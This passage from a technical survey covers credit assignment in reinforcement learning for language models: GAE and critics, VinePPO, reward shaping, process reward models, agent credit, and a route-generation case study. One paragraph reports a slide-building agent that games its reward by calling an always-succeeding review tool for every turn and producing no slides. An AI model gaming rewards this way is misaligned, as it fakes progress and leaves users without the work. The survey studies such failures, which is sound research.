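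Exact values would also remove most of the noise that comes from uniform credit. A prefix's value is the average of the values after each possible next step, weighted by their probabilities, so the credits at any prefix average zero. Credits at different steps are therefore uncorrelated, and their mean squares add up to the variance of the final score. With a 50% success rate, that total is 0.25, whatever the response's length. Uniform credit gives every token a mean square of 0.25, for a total of 250 over 1,000 tokens. In the earlier example of 1,000 coin-flip tokens, exact values would give the first token +0.5 or −0.5 and the other 999 tokens zero.

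### Generalised advantage estimation

In practice, the values have to come from an estimate. PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict them. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, set out the usual way to turn a critic's predictions V̂ into credit. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) starts with the one-step change in the prediction:

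δₜ = rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the final score at the last step and zero before it, and V̂ is zero once the response has ended. The advantage adds up the current and later changes, with less weight on those further ahead:

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The original formula also discounts later rewards, but language-model training usually leaves the discount out. At λ = 0, the credit for a step is just the change in the critic's prediction. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and, as *TPPO* (2026) shows for pass/fail rewards, the credit is the final score minus V̂(sₜ). λ therefore sets how far the estimate relies on the critic and how far on the observed outcome. With an exact critic, the response above would receive these credits:

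| λ | Mistake | Correction | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| 0.5 | +0.08 | +0.75 | +0.30 |
| 0.95 | +0.54 | +0.89 | +0.30 |
| 1 | +0.60 | +0.90 | +0.30 |

At λ = 1, the mistake gets +0.6 because this response recovered. The estimate is still correct on average, because 10% of continuations from the mistake succeed and give it +0.6, while 90% fail and give it −0.4, for a mean of −0.3. At λ = 0, an exact critic gives −0.3 from a single sample.

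An inaccurate critic reverses the comparison. If the critic's prediction stays at 0.4 after the mistake, then at λ = 0 the mistake gets zero credit in every sample, and more data will not correct this. At λ = 1 its average credit is still −0.3. Schulman and colleagues proved that λ = 1 gives an unbiased gradient however bad the critic is, whereas a lower λ adds bias if the critic is inaccurate. They regard bias as more harmful than noise, because a biased method can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited samples.

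### Why PPO's critic struggles with long responses

PPO samples responses, runs the critic on every prefix, computes advantages with GAE and uses them in its clipped objective. The critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model or the fine-tuned generator, with a single-number output. It learns by minimising the squared difference between its prediction at each prefix and the final score. The critic and its optimiser need considerable memory, which *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) puts at 112 GB for a generator with 7 billion parameters.

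The common default of λ = 0.95 comes from simulated robots and video games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode. In text, the only reward comes at the end, and its weight shrinks by 5% with each token further from the end. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the weight after 100 tokens as 0.95^100, or about 0.006. For most of a long response, the advantage therefore depends almost entirely on the critic. If the critic's training targets use the same λ, the critic also learns mainly from its own earlier predictions.

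Starting the critic as a copy of the reward model causes a second fault. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, point out that a reward model is trained to score only complete responses, so it tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The critic's predictions therefore rise along the response regardless of its content, and GAE turns this rise into positive advantages that are largest for the earliest tokens. When the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, its responses became much shorter and it scored only 5.6% on AIME problems.

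Yuan and colleagues' repair is to train the critic first on responses from a frozen generator, and to use λ = 1 for the critic's targets but a lower λ for the generator's advantages. The score rose to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO under the same length limit. With the repaired critic, a generator λ of 0.95 or 0.99 gave about 41% to 42%, while 0.9 gave 34.3% and 1.0 gave 29.4%. They also argue that any value function can be used at these lower settings without adding bias, but this contradicts Schulman and colleagues' result, which guarantees no added bias only at λ = 1.

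*VAPO* adds a λ of 1 − 1/(0.05 l), where l is the response's length in tokens. This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024, against 50 for DAPO, a strong method without a critic. Without the critic's initial training it scored 11, and with a fixed λ it scored 45. Part of the lead over DAPO comes from also training the model to imitate its own correct responses, without which VAPO scored 54. Even with this λ, the response's final score has a weight of only about two in a billion at the first token, whatever the length, so the credit for early tokens still depends on the critic.

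Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether a trained critic can tell good steps from bad ones. They estimated the true value of each prefix from 256 continuations. On competition mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model, the critic's predictions came within 0.05 of that estimate at most 65% of the time. When picking the best of five possible next steps, the critic did little better than chance for most of training. Its errors grew towards the end of the response, perhaps because openings resemble the training data more closely than later steps do.

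The usual check, explained variance, did not reveal this. Explained variance is the share of the variation in values that the critic's predictions account for. It was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. However, a critic could score this high mostly by separating easy prompts from hard ones, while credit depends on smaller differences within one response.

### Sampling continuations from each step

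VinePPO replaces the critic with direct sampling. It divides each response into steps at line breaks or punctuation marks, without splitting formulas. The current generator writes K new continuations from the start of each step (K = 9 by default), and their average score estimates the value of the text so far. A step's credit is the change in estimated value from its start to its end, and every token in the step receives that credit. The continuations are used only to estimate values, and the update is otherwise ordinary PPO on the original response.

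In one problem, f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, and the task is to find g(4). One response included a step to calculate f(4) instead of finding the x for which f(x) = 4. That step received a credit of −0.6, and most of the others received zero. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps have little or no effect on the chance of success, so the method leaves most of a response unchanged.

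The estimates are unbiased for any K, but they are rough with nine samples. At a true value of 0.5, the average of nine pass/fail results has a standard error of 0.17, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.24. In another response, two routine steps in adding fractions received −0.3 and +0.4, which could easily be chance. The estimates are far more precise where continuations nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. Such cases must be common, because 70% to 90% of the estimates fell within 0.05 of the true value, which is impossible with nine samples when the true value is exactly 0.5.

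VinePPO has to generate extra tokens, about as many as 50 full responses for a response of ten equal steps. This made each update slower. An update took 583 seconds on the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 312 for PPO, and 380 seconds instead of 80 on a 1.1-billion-parameter model. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy on competition mathematics in 2.8 times fewer updates on the larger model and 9 times fewer on the smaller one, which made it about 1.5 and 3 times faster overall. It also finished with higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO, RLOO and two imitation or preference methods on both models and both mathematics datasets. Increasing K from 1 to 3 to 9 raised accuracy and shortened total training time.

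These responses had at most 1,024 tokens. If the number of steps grows with length, the extra generation grows with the square of the length, so responses 20 times as long would need 400 times as many extra tokens. Developers can limit this by using longer steps, but that makes the credit coarser. Sampling also gives no credit when every continuation fails, as on the hardest graph puzzle.

### Giving the critic extra information

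A critic that receives only a prefix must estimate both the right answer and how the generator is likely to continue. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic evidence about both by including other responses to the same prompt, with their scores, in its input. The generator never receives this information, so it can be used as usual after training. The critic is a 1.7-billion-parameter language model trained on sets of 32 responses per prompt to predict the probability of success at every token.

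Given the prefix, the extra information must be independent of the token that the generator chooses next. This is because the critic's prediction acts as a baseline, which can add bias if it depends on that token. Other responses meet this condition because the generator samples them separately. They help the critic estimate the true value of a prefix without changing that value.

Giving the critic the response's own ending and score breaks the condition. A critic given the score can minimise its error by predicting that score at every prefix. In the example at the start of this section, it would predict 1.0 at all three prefixes instead of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7. Every step would then get zero credit at any λ, so training would have no signal.

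Manvi and colleagues confirmed this by training three critics on the same targets and comparing their predictions on new responses with those of the full method. The correlation was 0.57 for a critic given no extra information and 0.70 for one given the right answer. For a critic given the response and its score, both the training error and the correlation fell to zero, so a low training loss can be a sign of leakage.

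Accuracy was measured at nine evenly spaced prefixes of each of 16 responses, with the true value at each prefix estimated from eight continuations. The table gives the squared errors.

| Part of the response | Critic with prefix only | Critic with other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Late | 0.05 | 0.02 |

In the middle of a response, where most of the reasoning happens, the ordinary critic was worse than a constant guess of 0.5, which has a squared error of at most 0.25. Including more responses in the input helped, but with diminishing returns. The fitted trend implies that doubling the number of responses lowers the critic's loss by about 10%.

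They then trained a generator of the same size on 1,024 new samples, with the critic fixed.

| Method | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.48% | 45.55% |
| GRPO | 18.96% | 58.05% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.29% | 55.08% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.46% | 47.81% |
| PPO, critic with other responses, λ = 0.99 | 16.56% | 57.42% |
| PPO, critic with other responses, λ = 0 | 29.27% | 70.31% |

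The better critic made no clear difference at λ = 0.99, where the observed outcome dominates, but it more than doubled the AIME score at λ = 0. The two λ = 0 rows are the cleanest comparison because both critics learned from the same stored responses. The comparison with GRPO is less clean because GRPO had no critic and did not use that data, and the count of 1,024 excludes the other scored responses in the critic's input. More data alone does not explain the gain, because imitating all the correct stored responses reached only 13.02% on AIME.

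This evidence comes from one 1.7-billion-parameter model, mathematics problems with pass/fail rewards, and a single short round of training. In a longer run the generator would change, and the critic and its example responses would go out of date unless developers refreshed them. The input is also long, at about a million tokens if all 32 responses reach the maximum of 32,000 tokens each.

Researchers still disagree about whether to lower λ. *Le Critique* (2026), which also gives the critic privileged information, advises against it because of the bias and uses λ = 1 throughout. Kazemnejad and colleagues likewise found λ = 1 best for ordinary PPO on short responses. The conflicting results can be reconciled if the best λ depends on how accurate the critic is within a response. A developer can check this accuracy before training by sampling 64 continuations from several prefixes in each of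 a few dozen responses, which estimates each prefix's value with a standard error of at most 0.06. The developer can then compare the changes in these estimates within each response with the changes the critic predicts. If they agree poorly, λ should stay close to 1.

### When an estimate is causal

A value can predict the outcome well without showing what a step caused. Zhang defines causal credit as the average difference in outcome between taking a step and taking an alternative, starting from the same state and continuing in the same way. If we restore the state before the step, run both options and keep everything else the same, the average difference in outcomes is an unbiased estimate of this effect.

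A step's credit depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a generator chooses step A 90% of the time and step B 10% of the time, and continuations succeed 90% of the time after A and 40% after B. The value before the choice is 0.85. A's credit is then +0.05 compared with the generator's usual behaviour, the comparison used in Aₜ, and +0.5 compared with B. Credit also depends on which generator writes the continuations, so a step that helps a strong model may do nothing for a weak one.

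Stored logs usually cannot show how much an action changed the outcome. Suppose an agent's environment has a hidden setting with two equally likely values, the agent always picks the tool that matches the setting, and every run succeeds. The first tool might work under both values and the second only under its own, which would make the first tool's average success rate higher by 0.5, or the reverse might be true. The logs would be identical in both cases, so even the sign of the credit is unknown, however much data there is. Logs can support a causal estimate only if they record everything that affected both the choice and the outcome, and if the agent sometimes took each action in comparable situations. A learned critic therefore gives a prediction, which needs checking against real continuations before it is treated as a causal effect.

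### Whether re-reading a prefix restores the state

VinePPO assumes that feeding the text of a prefix back into the generator restores the state at that point. This is nearly true for text generation, but the software may add numbers in a different order when processing a prefix than when generating it, which slightly changes the next-token probabilities.

*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured how much credit estimates change when the model reprocesses the prefix instead of resuming from its saved internal state. At tokens where the model's top two choices were close, the experiment forced each choice in turn, sampled four continuations from each and took the difference in success rates as the credit. In the main test, on school mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model, the sign of the credit changed at 33.8% of usable points when the model reprocessed the prefix. Some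 of these changes are noise, since repeating the test from the saved state changed the sign at 15.1% of points.

Most changes were between zero and a positive or negative credit, and the credit switched sign at only 3.9% of usable points. The average shift was indistinguishable from zero, so training that averages over many tokens should be largely unaffected. Methods that pick out a few critical tokens are more vulnerable. When Matteson selected tokens with a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction, the sets chosen with saved and re-read prefixes overlapped by 0.68 (1 means identical), compared with 0.84 for two runs from the saved state. The differences disappeared with software whose arithmetic does not depend on how it groups requests.

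For an agent, the transcript is only part of the state. Suppose an agent would succeed 60% of the time, but at turn 3 it deletes a file it needs, and its chance of success falls to 10%. The deletion should get a credit of −0.5. If a developer estimates the chance of success before the deletion by rerunning the agent from the turn 2 transcript without restoring the file, those continuations also succeed about 10% of the time. The deletion then gets a credit of about zero, and earlier turns may get the negative credit instead. Databases, sent messages, web pages and usage limits can cause the same problem.

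Zhang therefore separates three kinds of replay that papers often treat as one: re-reading the text, resuming the model's saved internal state, and restoring a checkpoint of the environment. Agents that change their environment need the checkpoint. For software tasks, a developer can save the disk and running processes before each turn and start every continuation from that copy. Running the same branch several times shows how much of a measured credit is noise. A developer cannot rewind a live website or a human user, so credit estimates in those settings remain predictions. The safest way to test these predictions is to check whether training on them raises the success rate.

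## Scoring steps directly or dividing the final score

Critics and sampled continuations leave the reward at the end of the sequence and estimate how each step changed the expected reward. A developer can instead divide the final score among the steps or train a model to score steps directly. Both give feedback before the sequence ends, but some versions also change which behaviour receives the most reward.

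### Dividing the final score

Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced return decomposition in *RUDDER* (2019). As Zhang describes it, the method trains a sequence model to predict the final score from a partial trajectory. If the prediction after t steps is gₜ, then step t earns gₜ − gₜ₋₁. Suppose an agent picks up a key and the prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.8. That step earns 0.5 immediately, even if the agent takes a long time to reach the door. The step rewards add up to the last prediction minus the initial prediction g₀, which is the same for every attempt at the task. Adding the last prediction's error to the final step's reward makes the total equal the true score minus g₀. A perfect predictor would be the value function, and the step rewards would equal the credits Aₜ.

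Developers who already have a reward model may not need to train a predictor. A reward model normally reads its score from the last token's internal state, but the same output layer also gives a number at every earlier token. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use the changes in that number as token rewards:

rₜ = R(x, y₁…yₜ) − R(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

In one example, the prompt asks whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, the answer scores 0.8, and the word "Yes" receives the largest share of that score. The method adds almost no computation. Its weakness is that the scores for unfinished text can be unreliable, which is also a problem for critics copied from reward models.

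The main experiment used PPO on general questions. GPT-4 compared each model's answers before and after reward training, and comparisons that were neither wins nor losses were ties.

| Generator | PPO, wins / losses | PPO with redistribution, wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 33.5% / 31.5% | 59.5% / 20.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 38.0% / 25.5% | 44.5% / 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% / 22.0% | 33.5% / 28.5% |

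The oldest model, LLaMA-7B, improved a great deal. For the two newer ones, wins and losses rose by similar amounts, so the margin of wins over losses barely changed, even though the reward model's score rose for all three. On summaries of Reddit posts, redistribution raised the win rate by 9 points for LLaMA-7B and 5.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, and lowered it by half a point for LLaMA3-8B.

Li and colleagues also tested how accurate the division needs to be. They added random noise to each token's reward, about as large as the natural spread of rewards within the response, and subtracted the total noise from the last token's reward. Training with these noisy rewards still beat training with the sparse reward, so a large part of the benefit doesn't depend on accurate token-level credit. But a rival method that divides the score according to the reward model's attention weights ended with a lower average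 reward than plain PPO on the question-answering task. Li and colleagues expect little improvement on mathematics or code without specialised data, because their method credits tokens rather than whole reasoning steps.

### When extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. Choose any function Φ of the partial sequence, called the potential, and set it to zero once the sequence has ended. Then add to the reward for each step

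Fₜ = Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

Over a sequence of T steps, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

F₀ + F₁ + … + F_T₋₁ = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) = −Φ(s₀)

The remainder depends only on the prompt, so every response to that prompt loses the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Neither does the tilted distribution, because the factor exp(−Φ(s₀)/β) appears in every term and cancels when the probabilities are normalised. If training discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, the first term of Fₜ must be γΦ(sₜ₊₁).

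Redistribution is a form of potential-based reward shaping, with the reward model's score for a prefix as the potential. At the last step, the shaping term is zero minus the score of the previous prefix, and adding it to the original reward R(x, y) gives exactly the redistributed reward.

The guarantee covers the optimum but not the speed of learning, and the same algebra limits what shaping can contribute. Under shaped rewards the value function becomes V − Φ, so before the last step the advantage is

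Fₜ + [V(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ₊₁)] − [V(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ)] = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Shaping changes nothing when the critic is exact, but it helps when the critic is inaccurate, because the potential supplies information that the critic has not yet learned. In RLOO or GRPO with a single total reward per response, shaping has no effect, since it shifts the reward of every sample for the prompt by the same constant. It matters in these methods only if each token receives credit for the rewards that come after it.

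Many popular dense rewards break the condition. Progressive point matching lets failed trajectories keep partial credit, so the potential does not return to zero. Rewarding increases in progress without penalizing decreases lets an agent undo and repeat a step to earn the reward again. Bonuses for valid tool calls, bonuses for confident actions and raw step-correctness scores are not differences in a potential. Some developers break the condition on purpose to make long tasks learnable or outputs shorter, but they then need to check what the new optimum is.

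In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to build slide decks with 14 tools. Each action earned the resulting change in the deck's quality score, plus a bonus of 0.01 if the tool call succeeded or minus 0.02 if it failed. They describe this reward as potential-based, but only the quality term is. After 200 training steps, the model completed 95.8% of its decks. After 1,000 steps, the small bonus had led it to spend all 35 turns calling a tool that reviews the deck, which always succeeds. It earned a total of 0.35 from these calls and produced no slides.

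The loop reliably earned some reward, and training settled on it even though a finished deck of the earlier quality would have earned more than 0.7. The quality term alone would have given the loop no reward. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam also blame the absence of a KL penalty and the use of only two samples per group. The average training reward rose while the model was losing the ability to do the task, so the problem was not visible in the reward curve.

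### Sentence-level scores and Shapley values

A single token often has too little meaning to judge on its own. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, therefore train a reward model to score sentences. A separate program finds the sentence boundaries, because full stops also occur in decimals and code. Each sentence's score is the reward model's output at the end of the sentence minus its output at the start.

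Human preferences are available only for complete responses, so the sentence scores have to be combined into one number for training. Qiu and colleagues add them using a learned weight for each sentence, based on how closely the text so far matches the full response. With equal weights, the sum would telescope to the model's output for the whole response minus its output for the prompt. The prompt's part cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, which would leave an ordinary response-level model. An 8-billion-parameter model with learned weights beat a response-level one by 2.7% on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers. In comparisons judged by another language model, generators trained or selected with it also won more often than those using the rival reward models.

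If each step is credited with the change in score from one prefix to the next, its credit depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a solution contains step A and then step B, and a scorer evaluates whichever steps are present. If success requires both steps, adding A changes nothing and B gets all the credit. If either step is enough, A gets all the credit and B gets none. Deleting one step at a time from the full solution instead gives both steps full credit in the first case and no credit in the second. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, average a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could have been added.

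| | Change as each step appears (A, B) | Loss when one step is deleted (A, B) | Shapley value (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps needed | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Either step enough | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Shapley values always add up to the final score minus the score with no steps. They give equal credit to steps that contribute equally and no credit to steps that never change the score. SCAR (2025), which Zhang reviews, applies them to segments of a response. Calculating the values exactly requires scoring every subset of segments, about a million for 20 segments, so SCAR estimates them from a sample. Many of these subsets are texts with gaps, which are rare in a reward model's training data.

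Shapley credit causes a further difficulty for token-level training because a segment's Shapley value depends on the text that comes after it. PPO normally credits a token only with rewards from that point onwards, on the assumption that the token cannot affect earlier rewards. With Shapley credit, it can, so leaving out the earlier rewards biases the gradient, even though the total for the response is right. A developer can avoid this bias by giving every token the full total, but that removes the fine-grained credit.

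### Process reward models and padding

A process reward model scores each step directly instead of dividing a final score among the steps. Its training labels can come from people who mark the steps of a solution as right or wrong, or from sampling. Math-Shepherd, an early automatic method that Zhang describes, continues a solution several times from each step and labels the step correct if enough of the continuations reach the right answer. OmegaPRM needs less computation because it repeatedly divides the solution instead of testing every step in turn.

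Such scores work well for ranking finished solutions, but their sum is a poor training reward. Suppose the model scores a correct step 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1.

| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sound steps | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| The same solution padded to 10 sound steps | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 10 sound steps and 1 wrong step | 9.1 | 0.83 | 0.1 |

If the step scores are added up, the generator does best by adding safe restatements, and a long wrong solution can score higher than a short right one. Averaging the scores removes the reward for length itself, but padding still reduces the effect of a bad step. PURE (2025) uses the minimum score. In Zhang's account, it defines the value of a partial solution as the expected score of the worst remaining step, so extra good steps cannot make up for a bad one.

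The minimum depends heavily on the accuracy of the step scores. If the process reward model wrongly gives a low score to 5% of sound steps, and these errors are independent, then 40% of flawless ten-step solutions and 64% of flawless twenty-step solutions will have at least one step scored too low. The generator may then learn to write fewer steps and put more into each. Another remedy is to reward the change in the estimated chance of success instead of the score itself. A restatement that leaves this estimate unchanged then receives no reward. If the final outcome replaces the last estimate, this method is potential-based shaping. It requires a process model that estimates the chance of success, not just whether a step is correct.

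### Credit for an agent's turns

Scoring an agent's steps raises problems that scoring a written solution does not, because no one can judge a search query without knowing what it returns, and one trajectory may mix planning, tool calls and error recovery. Most methods assign credit to each complete turn. GiGPO (2025) does this without a critic by grouping turns from different trajectories that started from the same state and comparing how those trajectories ended. AgentPRM (2025) trains a critic on predicted values, since restarting the environment from every turn would take too many resources. Zhang cites AgentPRM's reported eightfold gain in sample efficiency over using labels from sampled continuations.

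Hindsight credit uses the known outcome to re-examine earlier choices. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, and let h(a | s, success) be the share of successful runs through s in which it chose a. By Bayes' rule,

P(success | s, a) = P(success | s) × h(a | s, success) / π(a | s)

Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of runs through a state and chooses a certain tool there in 20% of all those runs, but in 40% of the successful ones. Runs that use the tool then succeed 60% of the time, so its credit is 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3. The calculation requires a good estimate of h, the 40% in this example, which is difficult to get when few runs pass through the same state. HCAPO (2026) has a language model read the finished trajectory and generate alternative continuations for each turn. Zhang warns that the result depends on how that model represents the environment, and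 that knowing the outcome does not show whether an action contributed to it or the agent was lucky.

*TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test, checking in the environment whether the task still succeeds without a given step. It takes a successful trajectory, removes one step and any later steps that have become impossible, and replays the rest. If the task still succeeds, the removed steps were redundant. The test can miss redundant steps. In one example, an agent opens a cabinet, walks to the bathroom, walks back and takes some clothes. The detour was pointless, but removing only the walk back makes the task fail. The test also cannot show whether actions that gather information without changing anything were needed, because the replay succeeds without them. *TrajEvolve* therefore labels all such actions as necessary.

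A 1.5-billion-parameter model learns to predict the labels. Reward training then reduces a successful trajectory's reward in proportion to its share of redundant steps and adds 0.5 to the advantage of each necessary step. The method also builds new trajectories from old ones by deleting redundant steps, correcting badly formatted actions, and restarting failed attempts from just before the first error. Clean examples are otherwise scarce on long tasks. If each of 30 steps has an independent 10% chance of being redundant, only 4% of trajectories have no redundant steps.

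The tests used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives success rates.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 78.1% | 87.5% | 58.3% | 65.9% |
| RLOO | 74.2% | 81.5% | 66.7% | 76.0% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 88.3% | 67.2% | 68.8% |
| TrajEvolve | 92.2% | 95.3% | 71.9% | 82.0% |

Successful ALFWorld runs took 7.9 steps on average, compared with 11.3 under GRPO. However, removing the rebuilt trajectories hurt performance more than removing the step-level credit, so more of the gain comes from better training examples than from better credit. The labels also show only whether a step was needed for the route the agent took. Every step of a roundabout route could be necessary to that route, so an agent that always took one might have no steps labeled redundant.

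Another approach, which needs less computation, uses the generator's uncertainty. As the formula 1 − Σ π(v)² implies, a policy gradient makes larger updates where the generator is unsure and smaller ones where it is confident. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reverse this in *Harnessing Uncertainty*. They compute H, the average entropy of the next-token distributions over a turn, and rescale it to between 0 and 1 within the batch. They then multiply the trajectory's advantage by exp(−kH) divided by the batch average of exp(−kH), so confident turns get larger updates in both successful and failed trajectories. They also add a bonus if the next turn is confident.

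With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, the change raised GRPO's score from 65.6% to 73.7% and DAPO's from 80.8% to 88.1%. The gains on WebShop were 0.6 to 3.7 points. On search tasks with a 32-billion-parameter model, the average score rose from 62.0 to 65.3, and either term alone gave about half of that gain or somewhat more. Plain DAPO became unstable after about 240 updates, while the modified version did not.

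This method weights updates but does not measure which turns helped, so a confident mistake in a run that succeeds anyway receives extra reinforcement. CARL (2025), another method in Zhang's survey, treats uncertainty the opposite way. It updates only the high-entropy actions, on the grounds that these are the real decisions, and matched full training with 72% fewer gradient updates. Both results can be right, since the first method aims for stability and CARL aims for efficiency, but they show that entropy alone is not enough to determine how much credit a turn deserves.

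Comparing results across papers does little to show whether scoring steps directly works better than dividing the final score. Wang and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both ran GRPO on ALFWorld with the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model, but got 65.6% and 78.1% respectively. That difference is larger than the improvement either paper reports over its strongest baseline.

### When finer credit pays

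Scoring every step does not always make learning much easier than giving one score at the end. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compared learning from the total reward of each trajectory with learning from a separate reward for each step. They proved that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, learning from total rewards requires more data by at most a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps. The coverage assumption reconciles this with the earlier result that the number of trajectories needed under sparse rewards can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

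Coverage is the largest ratio between how often the target policy takes some action in some state and how often the data contain it:

C = max π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

where π(s, a) and μ(s, a) are the frequencies under the target policy and in the data. The amount of data needed grows with C, and the theorem is useful only when C is moderate.

Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, the data come from random choices, and each right choice adds one point to the total score. The only state that matters is the step number, and the data contain each right choice half as often as a perfect policy would make it, so C is 2. Only about one trajectory in a million is perfect, but the learner does not need one. It can compare the average total for trajectories that took one option at step 7 with the average for those that took the other. The true difference is one point, and with 400 trajectories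 the standard error is about 0.2. The same 400 trajectories can be used for all 20 steps. Learning from step-level scores would take fewer trajectories, but not exponentially fewer.

Now suppose that the learner gets a reward only if it makes 20 right choices in a row. The state must record whether every choice so far has been right. Only about one in a million random trajectories gets every choice right, so C is about a million. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is useless. A learner told where its first mistake was after each failure would need at most 21 attempts, because each failure would reveal one more right choice.

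Text generation with a pass/fail reward is closer to the second case. The state is the entire prefix, so different routes to the same partial result count as different states. If the target is the reference model restricted to its successes, each successful sequence becomes 1/p times as likely, where p is the original success rate, and the coverage term C equals 1/p. On long tasks, C grows exponentially with the number of required sub-steps, so it still reflects the difficulty of the task.

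The case for step-level feedback is therefore strongest when complete successes are rare but something can reliably recognise partial ones. When the generator already succeeds fairly often, the theorem suggests that final scores contain enough information in principle. But a polynomial factor can still require much more data, and the theorem describes what a well-designed learner could extract from that data, which may be far more than GRPO does. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie suggest that any benefit of step supervision in experiments probably comes from the limits of current algorithms. They also prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward when a verifier or sampled continuations are available. This agrees with the telescoping argument, since changes in value add up to the final score minus a constant.

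Experiments have not yet shown how much finer credit assignment improves results when methods use the same amount of computation. Zhang audited the reporting in 42 papers that propose credit-assignment methods for language models. Forty compared their method with one that uses a single score per trajectory, and 39 tested the effect of removing the credit component. But only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget in their comparisons. Another 21 matched them in part, and the criterion did not apply to the other two. The audit counts these three conditions together, so it does not show how many papers matched computation. Only 21 gave a figure for their method's overhead, and only ten repeated the training to measure variation between runs. The 42 papers were not a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

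Zhang found no systematic answer to whether a fixed budget is better used for many trajectories with crude credit or fewer with precise credit, and conjectures that precise credit becomes worthwhile as trajectories get longer. A developer can settle the question for one task by comparing step-level credit with plain GRPO given the same resources. For example, if step-level credit doubles the time per update, GRPO should get twice as many samples per prompt. A second control is to shuffle the step credits within each response, which keeps their total and spread but removes their link to particular steps. If training with shuffled credits works equally well, the improvement did not come from knowing which steps mattered.

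## A complete case, the city route generator TrajGPT-R

TrajGPT-R generates driving routes through a city. It is small, but it combines a pretrained sequence model, a reward learned from demonstrations, per-step advantages and a reward-based update. Wang, Yang and colleagues (*TrajGPT-R*, 2026) built it because traffic planners need realistic trips and privacy rules restrict access to recorded ones. They describe it as the first route generator fine-tuned with an explicit reward model. *MobilityGPT* (2024) had already applied reinforcement learning from feedback on whole trajectories, so the newer part is learning the reward from past trips.

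### Trips as tokens

A trip is a list of road links (stretches of road). At each link, the model reads three tokens. The state token combines the current, origin and destination links with the departure time and the speed at departure. The action token is the number of the exit the vehicle takes. The return-to-go token is 1 while the vehicle is travelling and 0 once it arrives.

Because the exits are numbered, the model chooses among at most nine options at each step, even though the Tokyo network has 290,016 links. For two taxi datasets, Wang and colleagues divide the city into grid cells instead, and the nine actions are moves on the grid.

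Pretraining is plain imitation of the exits that drivers took.

### Why a target return gives little guidance

The three-token format comes from *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), where the return-to-go is the sum of all rewards still to come. The model learns from trajectories of mixed quality, and at generation time the user asks for a high return. In the paper's example, an agent on a graph loses a point for every step spent away from its goal. A model trained only on random walks produced shortest paths when asked for the highest return.

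Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show what this request does. Given unlimited data, the model chooses action a in state s, for a target return g, with probability

π(a | s, g) = μ(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

where μ is the behaviour in the data. Suppose 60% of drivers turn left at a junction and 40% turn right, and that 20% of those who turn left and 60% of those who turn right arrive exactly ten links later. Asking for a ten-link trip raises the probability of a right turn from 40% to 67%.

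TrajGPT-R's return token cannot do this. If every recorded trip reaches its destination, the token has the same value after a left turn as after a right turn, so the fraction equals 1 and the formula reduces to ordinary imitation. The token is also redundant, because the state already contains the current link and the destination.

Return conditioning can work even when rewards are sparse. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, an agent must pick up a key early to earn a reward at a door much later. After training on 10,000 random trajectories, their model succeeded 94.6% of the time. Imitating only the successful trajectories gave 95.1%, and imitating all 10,000 gave 1.6%.

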